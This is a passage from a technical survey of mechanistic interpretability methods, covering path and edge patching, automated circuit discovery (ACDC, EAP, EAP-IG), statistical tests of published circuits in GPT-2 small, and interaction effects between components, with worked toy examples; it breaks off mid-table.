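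A reply to the review agreed that low scores had discouraged people from using causal scrubbing, but listed several small models where explanations had done well. The writer had used their own version of the method to test an account of how a toy network performs modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and found that the account held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. All these successes were in toy or very small models, so they are compatible with Shlegeris's claim about larger ones.

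## From paths to edges: automated search and formal tests, 2023 to 2026

Path patching can test any set of paths, but researchers need another way to choose which sets to test. Since 2023, most automated methods have searched for important edges rather than paths, because a graph has far fewer edges. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, every component connects to every later one. A connection into an attention head counts as three edges, because the head has separate query, key and value inputs.

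| Receiving nodes | What each one reads | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 144 heads, with three inputs each | The embedding and all components in earlier layers | 31,320 |
| 12 MLPs | The same, plus the heads in their own layer | 1,014 |
| Output | The embedding and all 156 components | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

The same graph has about 2.7 × 10²² paths. A computer can try 32,491 patches one after another, and gradient methods can estimate the effects of all 32,491 at once.

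### ACDC: cutting edges one at a time

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), needs a graph, a set of reference inputs with matching counterfactual inputs, and a threshold τ. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual inputs and save all activations.
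2. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge.
3. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
4. At each node, cut the incoming edges one at a time. To cut an edge means to feed the receiving node the saved counterfactual value instead of the current one.
5. If the cut raises the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.

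The algorithm keeps earlier cuts in place, so it runs each test on a network it has already pruned. An example is the two-layer network from the earlier sections, where f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z². The reference input is 1, the counterfactual input is 3, and the reference output is 12. The table uses the distance from 12 instead of KL divergence, with τ = 5.

| Edge tested | Output if cut | Distance from 12 | Increase | Decision |
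|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ → output | 81 + 2 + 1 = 84 | 72 | 72 | Keep |
| f₀ → output | 9 + 6 + 1 = 16 | 4 | 4 | Cut |
| x → output | 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 | 6 | 2 | Cut |
| f₀ → f₁ | (6 + 1)² + 6 + 3 = 58 | 46 | 40 | Keep |
| x → f₁ | (2 + 3)² + 6 + 3 = 34 | 22 | 16 | Keep |
| x → f₀ | (6 + 1)² + 6 + 3 = 58 | 46 | 40 | Keep |

The final circuit has four edges and outputs 18. Its error is 6, although each cut added less than 5. In GPT-2 small, where the algorithm may cut more than 30,000 edges, many small increases can add up, so researchers have to measure the finished circuit's error separately.

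The order of the tests can also change the result. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, the algorithm cuts the first one it tests and then keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one experiment.

ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small on the task of completing a year range with a later year. Earlier manual work had identified all 68, and they covered all five component types in the manual circuit. ACDC was worse at finding components that work against the right answer. On the name-completion task, it missed the negative name movers when it scored circuits by logit difference, and it found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

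ACDC's success also depended on the replacement values. It recovered the circuits of two tiny transformers compiled from known programs perfectly with zeros but poorly with counterfactual values. The circuits used for comparison in the other tasks, such as the 1,041-edge name-completion circuit, were found by hand and are a less certain standard. Conmy and colleagues expect such circuits to include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

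### Estimating every patch from one gradient

ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Let e_r and e_c be the values that an edge carries on the reference and counterfactual inputs, and let L be the metric. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of cutting the edge as

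ΔL ≈ (e_c − e_r) · ∂L/∂e_r.

The derivative measures how fast L starts to change as the edge's value moves away from its reference value. The researcher can score all edges with one run on each input and one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate is exact only if L changes linearly. In the two-layer network, the edge from f₀ to f₁ carries 2 on the reference input and 6 on the counterfactual input. The derivative of f₁ at its reference input of 3 is 6, so EAP predicts a change of 4 × 6 = 24. The true change is 40, because f₁ becomes steeper as its input grows. A second-order term, which accounts for this curvature, would add the missing 16. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for language models.

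Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patches in a small model that completes variable names in Python documentation, and found that the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the real effects. Yet EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A method can pick out many of the right edges without measuring their effects accurately, so they suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to examine the rest.

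EAP fails where the derivative is zero. This always happens with KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero when the model runs unchanged, so every edge gets a score of zero. It can also happen when a component has saturated, meaning that a small change in its input has no effect, though a large one would.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the derivative over a series of blended inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows the idea of integrated gradients from earlier work on which input words matter. For an edge from u to v, the score is

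(z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(x_c + (k/m)(x_r − x_c))/∂z_v, summed over k = 1 to m,

where z_u and z_u′ are u's outputs on the reference and counterfactual inputs, and z_v stands for the input to v. The blending takes place between the token embeddings of the two prompts, since one cannot blend words directly. Five steps were enough in their experiments.

A score based on the average derivative can also differ from the effect of a real patch. In the two-layer network, the derivative of f₁ rises from 6 to 18 as the whole input moves from 1 to 3. Its average is 12, which gives the edge from f₀ to f₁ a score of 48, but the real patch has an effect of 40. They differ because the blended inputs change everything that f₁ reads, while the patch changes only what f₁ reads from f₀.

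Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model on the reference inputs, and 0 means it performs like the model on the counterfactual inputs. On the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. One reason was that EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which the rest of the circuit needed. EAP-IG found this edge.

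EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task, but neither could fully replace patching. On name completion, with logit difference as the metric, the faithfulness of their circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actual patching soon exceeded 0.8.

The comparison also showed why researchers should run a circuit instead of only checking which components it contains. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

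### What a set of edges says about paths

In an edge test, researchers choose which connections to cut. Every such test gives the same output as a particular path test on the treeified network, in which they choose an input for each path.

Let K be the set of edges that the researcher keeps. In the faithfulness test that Hanna and colleagues describe, a node v receives one of two values from each earlier node u:

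- If the edge from u to v is in K, v receives z_u, the value of u in the current run, which earlier cuts may have altered.
- If the edge is not in K, v receives z_u′, the value of u in an ordinary counterfactual run.

The matching path test gives the reference input x_r to every path made entirely of kept edges, and the counterfactual input x_c to all other paths. To prove that the outputs agree, we work forward from the input. For each node v, we take the part of the tree that ends at v and give x_r to the copies of the input whose route to v uses only kept edges. We need to show that v then has the value z_v from the edge test.

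This is true at the input, where both tests start with x_r. Now suppose it is true for every node upstream of v, and consider the branch of the tree that enters v from u.

- **The edge from u to v is kept.** A route through this branch is wholly kept exactly when its part up to u is wholly kept. By assumption, the branch therefore delivers z_u.
- **The edge is cut.** Every route through the branch contains a cut edge, so every copy of the input in it is x_c. The branch delivers the ordinary counterfactual value z_u′.

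In both cases, v receives the same value from u as in the edge test and applies the same function, so its value is also the same. Taking v to be the output completes the proof.

We can check this on the circuit that ACDC found above. Its four edges form two complete paths, one through f₁ alone and one through f₀ and then f₁. If we give these paths the value 1 and the others the value 3, we get (2 + 1)² + 6 + 3 = 18, as before.

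The proof also shows why edge tests avoid the exponential computation required by a general test on the tree. The tree may contain millions of copies of u, but each copy has one of only two values. The value is z_u if the copy's route to the output is entirely kept, and z_u′ if the route contains a cut. One counterfactual run and one altered run provide both values for every node.

A circuit with few edges can contain many paths. Suppose a circuit has two heads in each of ten layers, and each head feeds both heads in the next layer. Counting the connections to the input and output, it has 40 edges and 1,024 paths. If the circuit passes, those paths are sufficient together, but most of them might contribute nothing.

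Some claims about paths cannot be expressed as claims about edges. Suppose a and c both feed v, and v feeds both b and d. A researcher claims that a → v → b and c → v → d matter but that a → v → d does not. The first two paths together use all four edges, so keeping both paths also keeps a → v → d.

To illustrate the difference with numbers, let v add its two inputs, a and c. On the reference input, a is 1 and c is 2, and on the counterfactual input, a is 5 and c is 10. Suppose c → v → b is unimportant too.

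| Test | What b receives from v | What d receives from v |
|---|---|---|
| Edge test with all four edges kept | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Path test of the claim | 1 + 10 = 11 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Ordinary counterfactual run | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

The path test requires v to be 11 for one reader and 7 for the other, but an edge test can only set v to 3 or 15. In general, edges can express a set of paths only if the set includes every complete path that can be built from the edges of its paths.

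This limit matters when one head carries several kinds of information. A head might pass on both a name and its position, where one later head uses the name and another uses the position. An edge circuit that includes the head would pass even if the researcher had matched the sources to the wrong later heads, because the test lets all of the head's information through. The researcher could fix this by giving the name and the position separate nodes, if they occupy separate subspaces, or by making one copy of v for each later head and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

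### What researchers now call path patching

The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* still uses "path patching" for interventions on specific paths. Many recent studies use the term for a narrower experiment with one sender and one receiver, and some use it for activation patching.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, studied models that read a description of someone turning around in a room and have to name the object now in view. They tested one attention head at a time as the sender, with the output logits as the receiver. They replaced the head's value with its value from a prompt in which the last turn went the other way, and kept the other components at their original values. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles both text and images, the heads with large effects were mostly in layers 21 to 28.

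This experiment can show that what a head writes to the output depends on the direction of the last turn. It can't show that earlier heads are unimportant, because an early head may act mainly through later heads, which the procedure holds fixed. It also doesn't test any connection between two heads. Based on where the heads attend, Yang and colleagues suggest that head 22.1 gathers the candidate answers and passes them to later heads, which select one. A direct test would use 22.1 as the sender and the inputs of the later heads as receivers.

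*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. The method it calls path patching is actually activation patching, since it inserts one head's reference value into a counterfactual run and lets all later computation respond. Its "path effect" between two heads is the size of the change in the second head's output when the first is patched in this way. A nonzero effect shows that the first head influences the second by some route, possibly through several other heads, but doesn't show that this influence affects the classification.

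The scores in this study are also hard to interpret because the counterfactual barely changed the output. The average logit difference was 0.021 on the reference inputs and 0.089 on the counterfactual ones. The study divides each effect by this gap of −0.068, so its highest score, 4.25, represents a change in logit difference of only about −0.29. For comparison, the model's average logit difference is about 3.7 for one class of particle spray and −2.5 for the other.

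### Formal tests of six published circuits

A faithfulness score has no built-in threshold for what counts as high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests. Each test starts from the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, which the researcher rejects only if the data would be improbable under it. A circuit therefore passes unless the test finds strong evidence against that hypothesis.

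**Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The null hypothesis is

|P(circuit scores higher than model) − ½| < 0.1,

so the circuit should win on between 40 and 60 percent of inputs. The test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.001 lower than the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass.

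**Independence.** If the circuit performs the whole task, the rest of the model should contain no information about the task once the circuit's edges are cut. The null hypothesis is that the remaining model's score is statistically independent of the full model's score. Even a weak relationship counts as a failure, so a remaining bias toward common names could make the circuit fail the test.

**Minimality.** Every edge in the circuit should matter. To estimate how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new edges, and recorded the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for each circuit in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. A circuit fails if the test finds an edge whose removal does not clearly change the score more than 90 percent of these random removals did. The threshold for each edge is stricter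 in circuits with more edges, because more tests produce more false alarms.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's so far (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
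| Python documentation (small model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can meet all three standards. But a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit can also pass when the test has too little data to detect a defect. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real defect.

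The later-year and name-completion circuits failed the minimality test. About half the edges in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. The Python circuit passed, but it also contained a few edges that made no practical difference. The random edges used for comparison had almost no effect in that model, so even a tiny effect looked significant.

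Two further tests compared the circuits with random circuits instead of with an ideal. The name-completion and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges, and the induction and Python circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 percent. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, though a random circuit can do badly just because it lacks one or two essential edges.

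Rai and Ganguly made a similar comparison for their particle classifier, with a less decisive result. They measured the probability that the model ranks a random example of the right class above a random example of the other. The six heads they had selected scored 0.953, against an average of 0.869 for random sets of six, but 8 of the 200 random sets scored at least as high as the selected heads.

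Shi and colleagues also tested whether cutting a circuit does more damage than cutting random edges. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the Python circuit did not pass when the edges were drawn from the whole model.

For the two circuits in GPT-2 small, cutting only the circuit changed the output more than cutting every edge in the model. The equivalence between edges and paths makes this less surprising, because cutting every edge is the same as running the model on the counterfactual input. Cutting only some edges mixes two inputs, and the mixture can move the output further than either input does alone. The effect disappeared when zeros replaced the counterfactual values, so the damage from removing a circuit is not a reliable measure of its quality without a check on the replacement method.

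### How far scores depend on the procedure and the sample

Miller and colleagues examined the published circuits for name completion, Python documentation and recalling which sport an athlete plays. Small, apparently reasonable changes in how they replaced the rest of the model often affected the faithfulness score significantly.

Some of these changes alter the claim being tested. Keeping whole heads intact, as in the 2022 test of the name-completion circuit, tests a different claim from keeping only the edges in the circuit diagram. Comparing scores from two studies is informative only if both report which edges they cut, what replaced them and how they averaged the results.

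Even with a fixed procedure, the circuit can depend on which examples the researcher used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample. It distinguishes variance, the change in the circuit when the researcher draws a new sample of inputs, from robustness, which concerns the change under different counterfactuals or search settings.

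The study measures how much two circuits agree by dividing the number of edges they share by the total number of different edges in the two circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have 140 different edges between them, so they score 60/140, or 0.43. The study also measures how much the circuits' error varies, because two circuits with few common edges may still reproduce the behaviour equally well.

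High variance means that an edge's effect differs widely between inputs. If an edge matters on only one input in ten, a random sample of 20 inputs has a 12 percent chance of containing no such input, and a search using that sample would discard the edge. The scores are even less stable when an edge's effect depends on which other edges are intact.

Even a less detailed claim can change under these variations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared pairs of analyses that made different but defensible choices. When the circuits had the same number of edges and the claim was only about which band of layers dominates, the two analyses reached different conclusions in 27 percent of pairs. For random circuits the figure was 38 percent, so the search had found something real, but a researcher who ran a single analysis would have had no warning that the conclusion might change.

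When *Explanation Multiplicity* compared circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable than the random ones. With all sizes pooled, they appeared less stable, with disagreement in 73 percent of pairs against 68 percent for the random circuits. The larger random circuits caused this reversal. A random selection of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of the model, so every such circuit leads to the same claim and the random circuits agree perfectly.

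### Benchmarks and recent methods

Aaron Mueller and colleagues created *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare search methods under the same conditions. It scores each method by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a high score requires good results at more than one size.

The most successful methods in *MIB* used either attribution, as EAP and EAP-IG do, or mask optimisation. In mask optimisation, each component or edge has a weight that blends its reference and counterfactual values. Training adjusts all the weights together, rather than scoring each edge separately, to preserve the behaviour while keeping as few components or edges as possible. Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 then gives a circuit.

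*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that entrants improved on earlier results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. This fits the evidence on variance, since a single search is likely to select some edges only because of the sample it used.

Edge methods now run on much larger models than GPT-2 small. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used EAP-IG to study steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it refuse or comply with requests. They compared the same text with and without the vector, instead of comparing two prompts. The table counts only edges from the steering layer onwards.

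| Model | Edges | Edges needed for 85% faithfulness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

In Gemma 2 2B, random circuits twice the size of the selected one had a faithfulness below 10 percent, so the choice of edges mattered. The selected circuit had 16,100 edges, too many to inspect one at a time, so Cheng and colleagues drew conclusions from its overall composition. Almost none of the highest-scoring edges led to attention queries or keys, which suggested that steering mostly changes the information that heads move rather than where they attend. When they then held all attention weights fixed while steering, performance fell by only 8.83 percent.

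In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed a search that needs no counterfactual inputs. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, averaging over several paraphrases of each prompt to reduce the influence of wording. It then finds the main directions that these gradients share within each layer, and ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions.

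On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as or better than those from EAP and its variants. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the manual circuit. The rankings cover components but not the edges between them, so testing a claim about routes would still require a separate patching experiment. Zhang and colleagues also used counterfactual activations to evaluate the rankings, by replacing the highest-ranked components and measuring how much the output changed.

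## When the effect of one path depends on another, 2023 to 2026

Researchers often score paths or components one at a time and rank them by the result. In the two-layer network from the earlier sections, these separate scores do not add up to the whole effect. The treeified output is

(2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀,

with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 3.

| Copies changed from 1 to 3 | Output | Increase over 12 |
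|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 52 | 40 |
| x₂ | 28 | 16 |
| x₁ | 16 | 4 |
| x₀ | 14 | 2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 84 | 72 |
| All four | 90 | 78 |

The four separate increases sum to 62, which is 16 less than the joint increase. The gap comes from the two paths that meet inside f₁, which squares their sum. Changing x₃ raises that sum by 4 and changing x₂ raises it by 2, so changing both produces an extra 2 · 4 · 2 = 16. The copies x₁ and x₀ only add to the output, so they don't contribute to the gap. The extra 16 is an interaction effect, the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

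A path's measured effect also depends on the starting point. If every copy starts at 3 and only x₃ returns to 1, the output falls by 56 instead of 40. If only x₂ returns to 1, it falls by 32 instead of 16. Each path's effect depends on what the other path carries, so more careful measurement would not yield a single effect for either path.

### Voters and backups

Interactions affect circuit claims most visibly when a network has redundant components. In the majority-vote example from the background section, five identical components vote, and a path-patching test accepts any three of them. Ten different three-voter circuits therefore pass perfectly, and preferring the claim with the fewest paths leaves them tied, although the network uses all five voters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider a more realistic version, in which several correlated heuristics feed a function that levels off,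 such as a sigmoid. A set of heuristics with most of the voting power usually pushes the function to its flat part, so adding the rest barely improves the score.

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated their path-patching search on the damaged model and found other heads writing to the output. They called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names about equally and two mostly copy the repeated name.

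Later work found such compensation in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that during factual recall, knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another. It is therefore unclear whether the output should be attributed to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that replace it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several model families when they removed single heads on ordinary training text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. They traced part of it to the final layer normalisation, whose scale changes when a head is removed, and part to small groups of neurons that normally oppose the head.

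*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that "backup" components, which seem to switch on when a signal is removed, were opposing that signal all along, and that removing the signal also removes their opposition. The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict.

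A component that switches on would stay at its resting level until the signal fell far enough. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these the slope was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted two intermediate doses fairly well. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

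These results favour standing opposition over a switch, at least for the components tested. The researchers chose the 81 components for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for whole models. Both accounts involve an interaction, because a nonzero slope means that one component's contribution depends on another's state.

### Removing a component and restoring it

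Activation patching has the same ambiguity as the two-layer example. A researcher can replace a component's output in a reference run, or restore its reference output in a counterfactual run. In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues derived the exact difference between the two measurements.

Let a be the reference input, a′ the counterfactual input, and M a component. Y(a) is the model's ordinary output on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its output on a when M takes its value from a′. The two effects are

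removal effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

restoration effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

The removal effect equals the restoration effect plus an interaction term,

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

These are the two versions of the natural indirect effect compared earlier for Pearl's patient, who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin. Removing the aspirin has an effect of 1 and restoring it has an effect of 0, so the interaction is 1.

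In the two-layer network, the output is 12 on the reference input and 90 on the counterfactual input, so the effects are negative.

| Component | Output with it replaced in the reference run | Output with it restored in the counterfactual run | Removal effect | Restoration effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 56 | 30 | −44 | −60 | 16 |
| f₁ | 84 | 18 | −72 | −72 | 0 |

The interaction happens inside f₁, but only f₀ has a nonzero INT term. This is because INT measures how a component's output combines with everything that bypasses it, and the network only adds after f₁.

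The names for these effects can be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the removal effect the "natural indirect effect" and the restoration effect the "pure indirect effect". Pearl used "natural" for a change away from a baseline, so if the baseline is the counterfactual input, his natural indirect effect is what they call the pure indirect effect.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream before its layer and the other heads in that layer. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network computes from the stream that the component writes to. If Ψ is smooth,

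INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ over the states between the four runs. These derivatives measure curvature, or how fast the network's sensitivity changes as the stream changes.

To prove this, let g(s, t) be the output after applying a fraction s of the component's change and a fraction t of the bypass's change. The removal effect is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 with t = 1, and the restoration effect is the same change with t = 0. Their difference is the integral of the mixed second derivative of g over s and t from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, this integral equals δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

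For f₀, the component changes by −4, the bypass changes by −2, and the rest of the network computes z² + z, which has a second derivative of 2. The formula gives (−4) · 2 · (−2) = 16, as in the table.

The formula leads to an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature between the four runs).

The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the rest of the network adds their effects together. It should also tend to be small near the output, where little computation remains. The circuit's three heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small fit this pattern, with average interactions between 0.002 and 0.021, although an MLP and a layer normalisation still follow them. The bound is less useful for predicting the interaction in a particular experiment, because finding the largest curvature is harder than doing the four runs.

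How much the interaction matters in practice varies greatly between tasks. On subject-verb agreement, ranking components by removal and by restoration gave nearly identical orders, with a rank correlation of 0.996 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On name completion in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. The interaction was almost absent in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs. Researchers often check their methods on such models because the right circuit is known, but a method that ignores interactions could do well on most of them and still fail on a trained model.

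The choice of counterfactual also affects the interaction. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the key words of the name-completion prompts with similar ones, instead of using three unrelated names, the interaction mostly disappeared in GPT-2 small. The removal and restoration rankings then nearly agreed, but none of the circuit's four induction heads were in the top 26 of the removal ranking, although one of them, head 5.5, ranks second with unrelated names. The two rankings may therefore agree only because the counterfactual leaves part of the mechanism unchanged.

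### Which effect answers the question?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues connect the interaction to the recanting-witness structure that the residual stream creates around every component. Researchers can still measure the interaction in a neural network, because all four outputs in the formula come from ordinary or patched runs.

The remaining disagreement is about which effect to measure. The removal effect is how much the behaviour depends on a component while the rest of the network processes the reference input. The restoration effect is how much of the behaviour the component can bring back by itself. Someone who plans to disable a component needs the removal effect, while someone looking for a component that carries the answer may learn more from the restoration effect.

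Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the removal effect as the component's own effect plus an interaction. Restoration seems like the cleaner measurement under this description only because of which input counts as the baseline. If the two inputs exchange roles, removal becomes restoration with the opposite sign, while the interaction term stays the same. The original removal effect then fits the definition of a path-specific effect, and the original restoration effect contains the interaction.

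### What each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name-completion prompts. The table gives some results in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Removal effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
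| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

When Wang and colleagues path-patched only the direct route from name mover 9.6 to the output and held the other heads fixed, the logit difference dropped sharply. Removing the whole head raises the average logit difference, because later heads respond to its absence, so its removal effect makes it look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. A route-specific test can therefore find a contribution that removing the whole head conceals.

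The four backups that resemble name movers also rank low by removal, between 15th and 128th, though they rank between 4th and 12th by restoration.

Ranking heads by restoration alone, with the interaction subtracted, introduces other errors. The circuit contains nine heads that detect the repeated name or supply information for detecting it. All nine are in the top 26 when heads are ranked by removal, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 when they are ranked by restoration.

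These nine heads affect the output through later heads. Restoring a name mover's output writes "Mary" directly into the residual stream, while restoring an induction head only helps later heads avoid the position of the repeated name. The counterfactual sentence contains three other names, so even if the later heads respond, they have no "Mary" to copy. A low restoration score therefore doesn't mean that the head is unimportant in a normal run.

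The comparison has two weaknesses. The 26-head circuit is not a neutral standard, because Wang and colleagues found most of it by inserting counterfactual values into reference runs, and the removal effect measures insertions in the same direction. This may help the removal ranking recover the heads that detect repetition. The comparison also uses average effects, although the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect is larger than its average.

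Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction rather than trying to eliminate it. A large value means that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the network, and the sign is some evidence of the component's role. Name movers mostly have negative interactions, and heads that affect the output through later heads have positive ones. But the negative name movers also have positive interactions, so the sign alone cannot identify a head's role.

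### Interactions within a group

INT compares one component with everything that bypasses it. A different term describes how two components affect each other when a researcher removes both. Let Y(A) be the output with A replaced by its counterfactual value, Y(A, B) the output with both replaced, and Y(∅) the ordinary output on the reference input. The cross-interaction is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅).

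The interaction term equals the change in the effect of removing A once B is already gone, and vice versa. It is negative when one component merely relays the other's signal, because removing the second then does little further damage. It is positive when either component can replace the other, because removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

For a larger group, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the total removal effect equals the sum of

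- the removal effects of the individual components, and
- one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components.

The cross-interaction of a subset T is

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T. The alternating signs subtract whatever smaller subsets already explain. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any network and any way of dividing it into components. It does not make the terms easy to find. A circuit of 26 heads has 67,108,837 cross-interactions.

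Checking pairs may not be enough. Suppose the output is a majority vote, which is 1 if at least three of the five voters carry their reference values and 0 otherwise.

| Subset size | Number of subsets | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (removal effect) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| All | | | 1 |

Every individual effect and every pairwise interaction is zero, yet removing all five voters changes the output from 1 to 0. INT is also zero for each voter, because changing one vote never changes the result from either starting point. A researcher would have to remove three voters together to see that any of them mattered. The interactions among three or more voters mostly cancel one another, so they are hard to interpret individually.

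In the greater-than circuit of GPT-2 small, removing MLP 1 lowers the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that MLP 2 partly does the same job as MLP 1, whereas the original description of the circuit treated the early MLPs mainly as a chain.

Pairwise tests also complicate the account of the backup heads. If a backup takes over from the name movers, its effect should grow when they are removed. Head 10.2 fits this account, as its removal effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 normally harms performance, with an effect of −0.36, but helps by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. The effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 change by at most about 0.02, even though these three resemble name movers most closely and have negative INT. These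 findings don't directly contradict the 2022 result because the methods differed. Wang and colleagues replaced heads with average values and selected the backups by their direct effect on the output, whereas the new experiment used values from individual counterfactual prompts and let later components respond.

### Removing 144 heads does less damage than removing 26

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also divided the model's heads into the 26 in the circuit and the other 118.

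| Heads replaced | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
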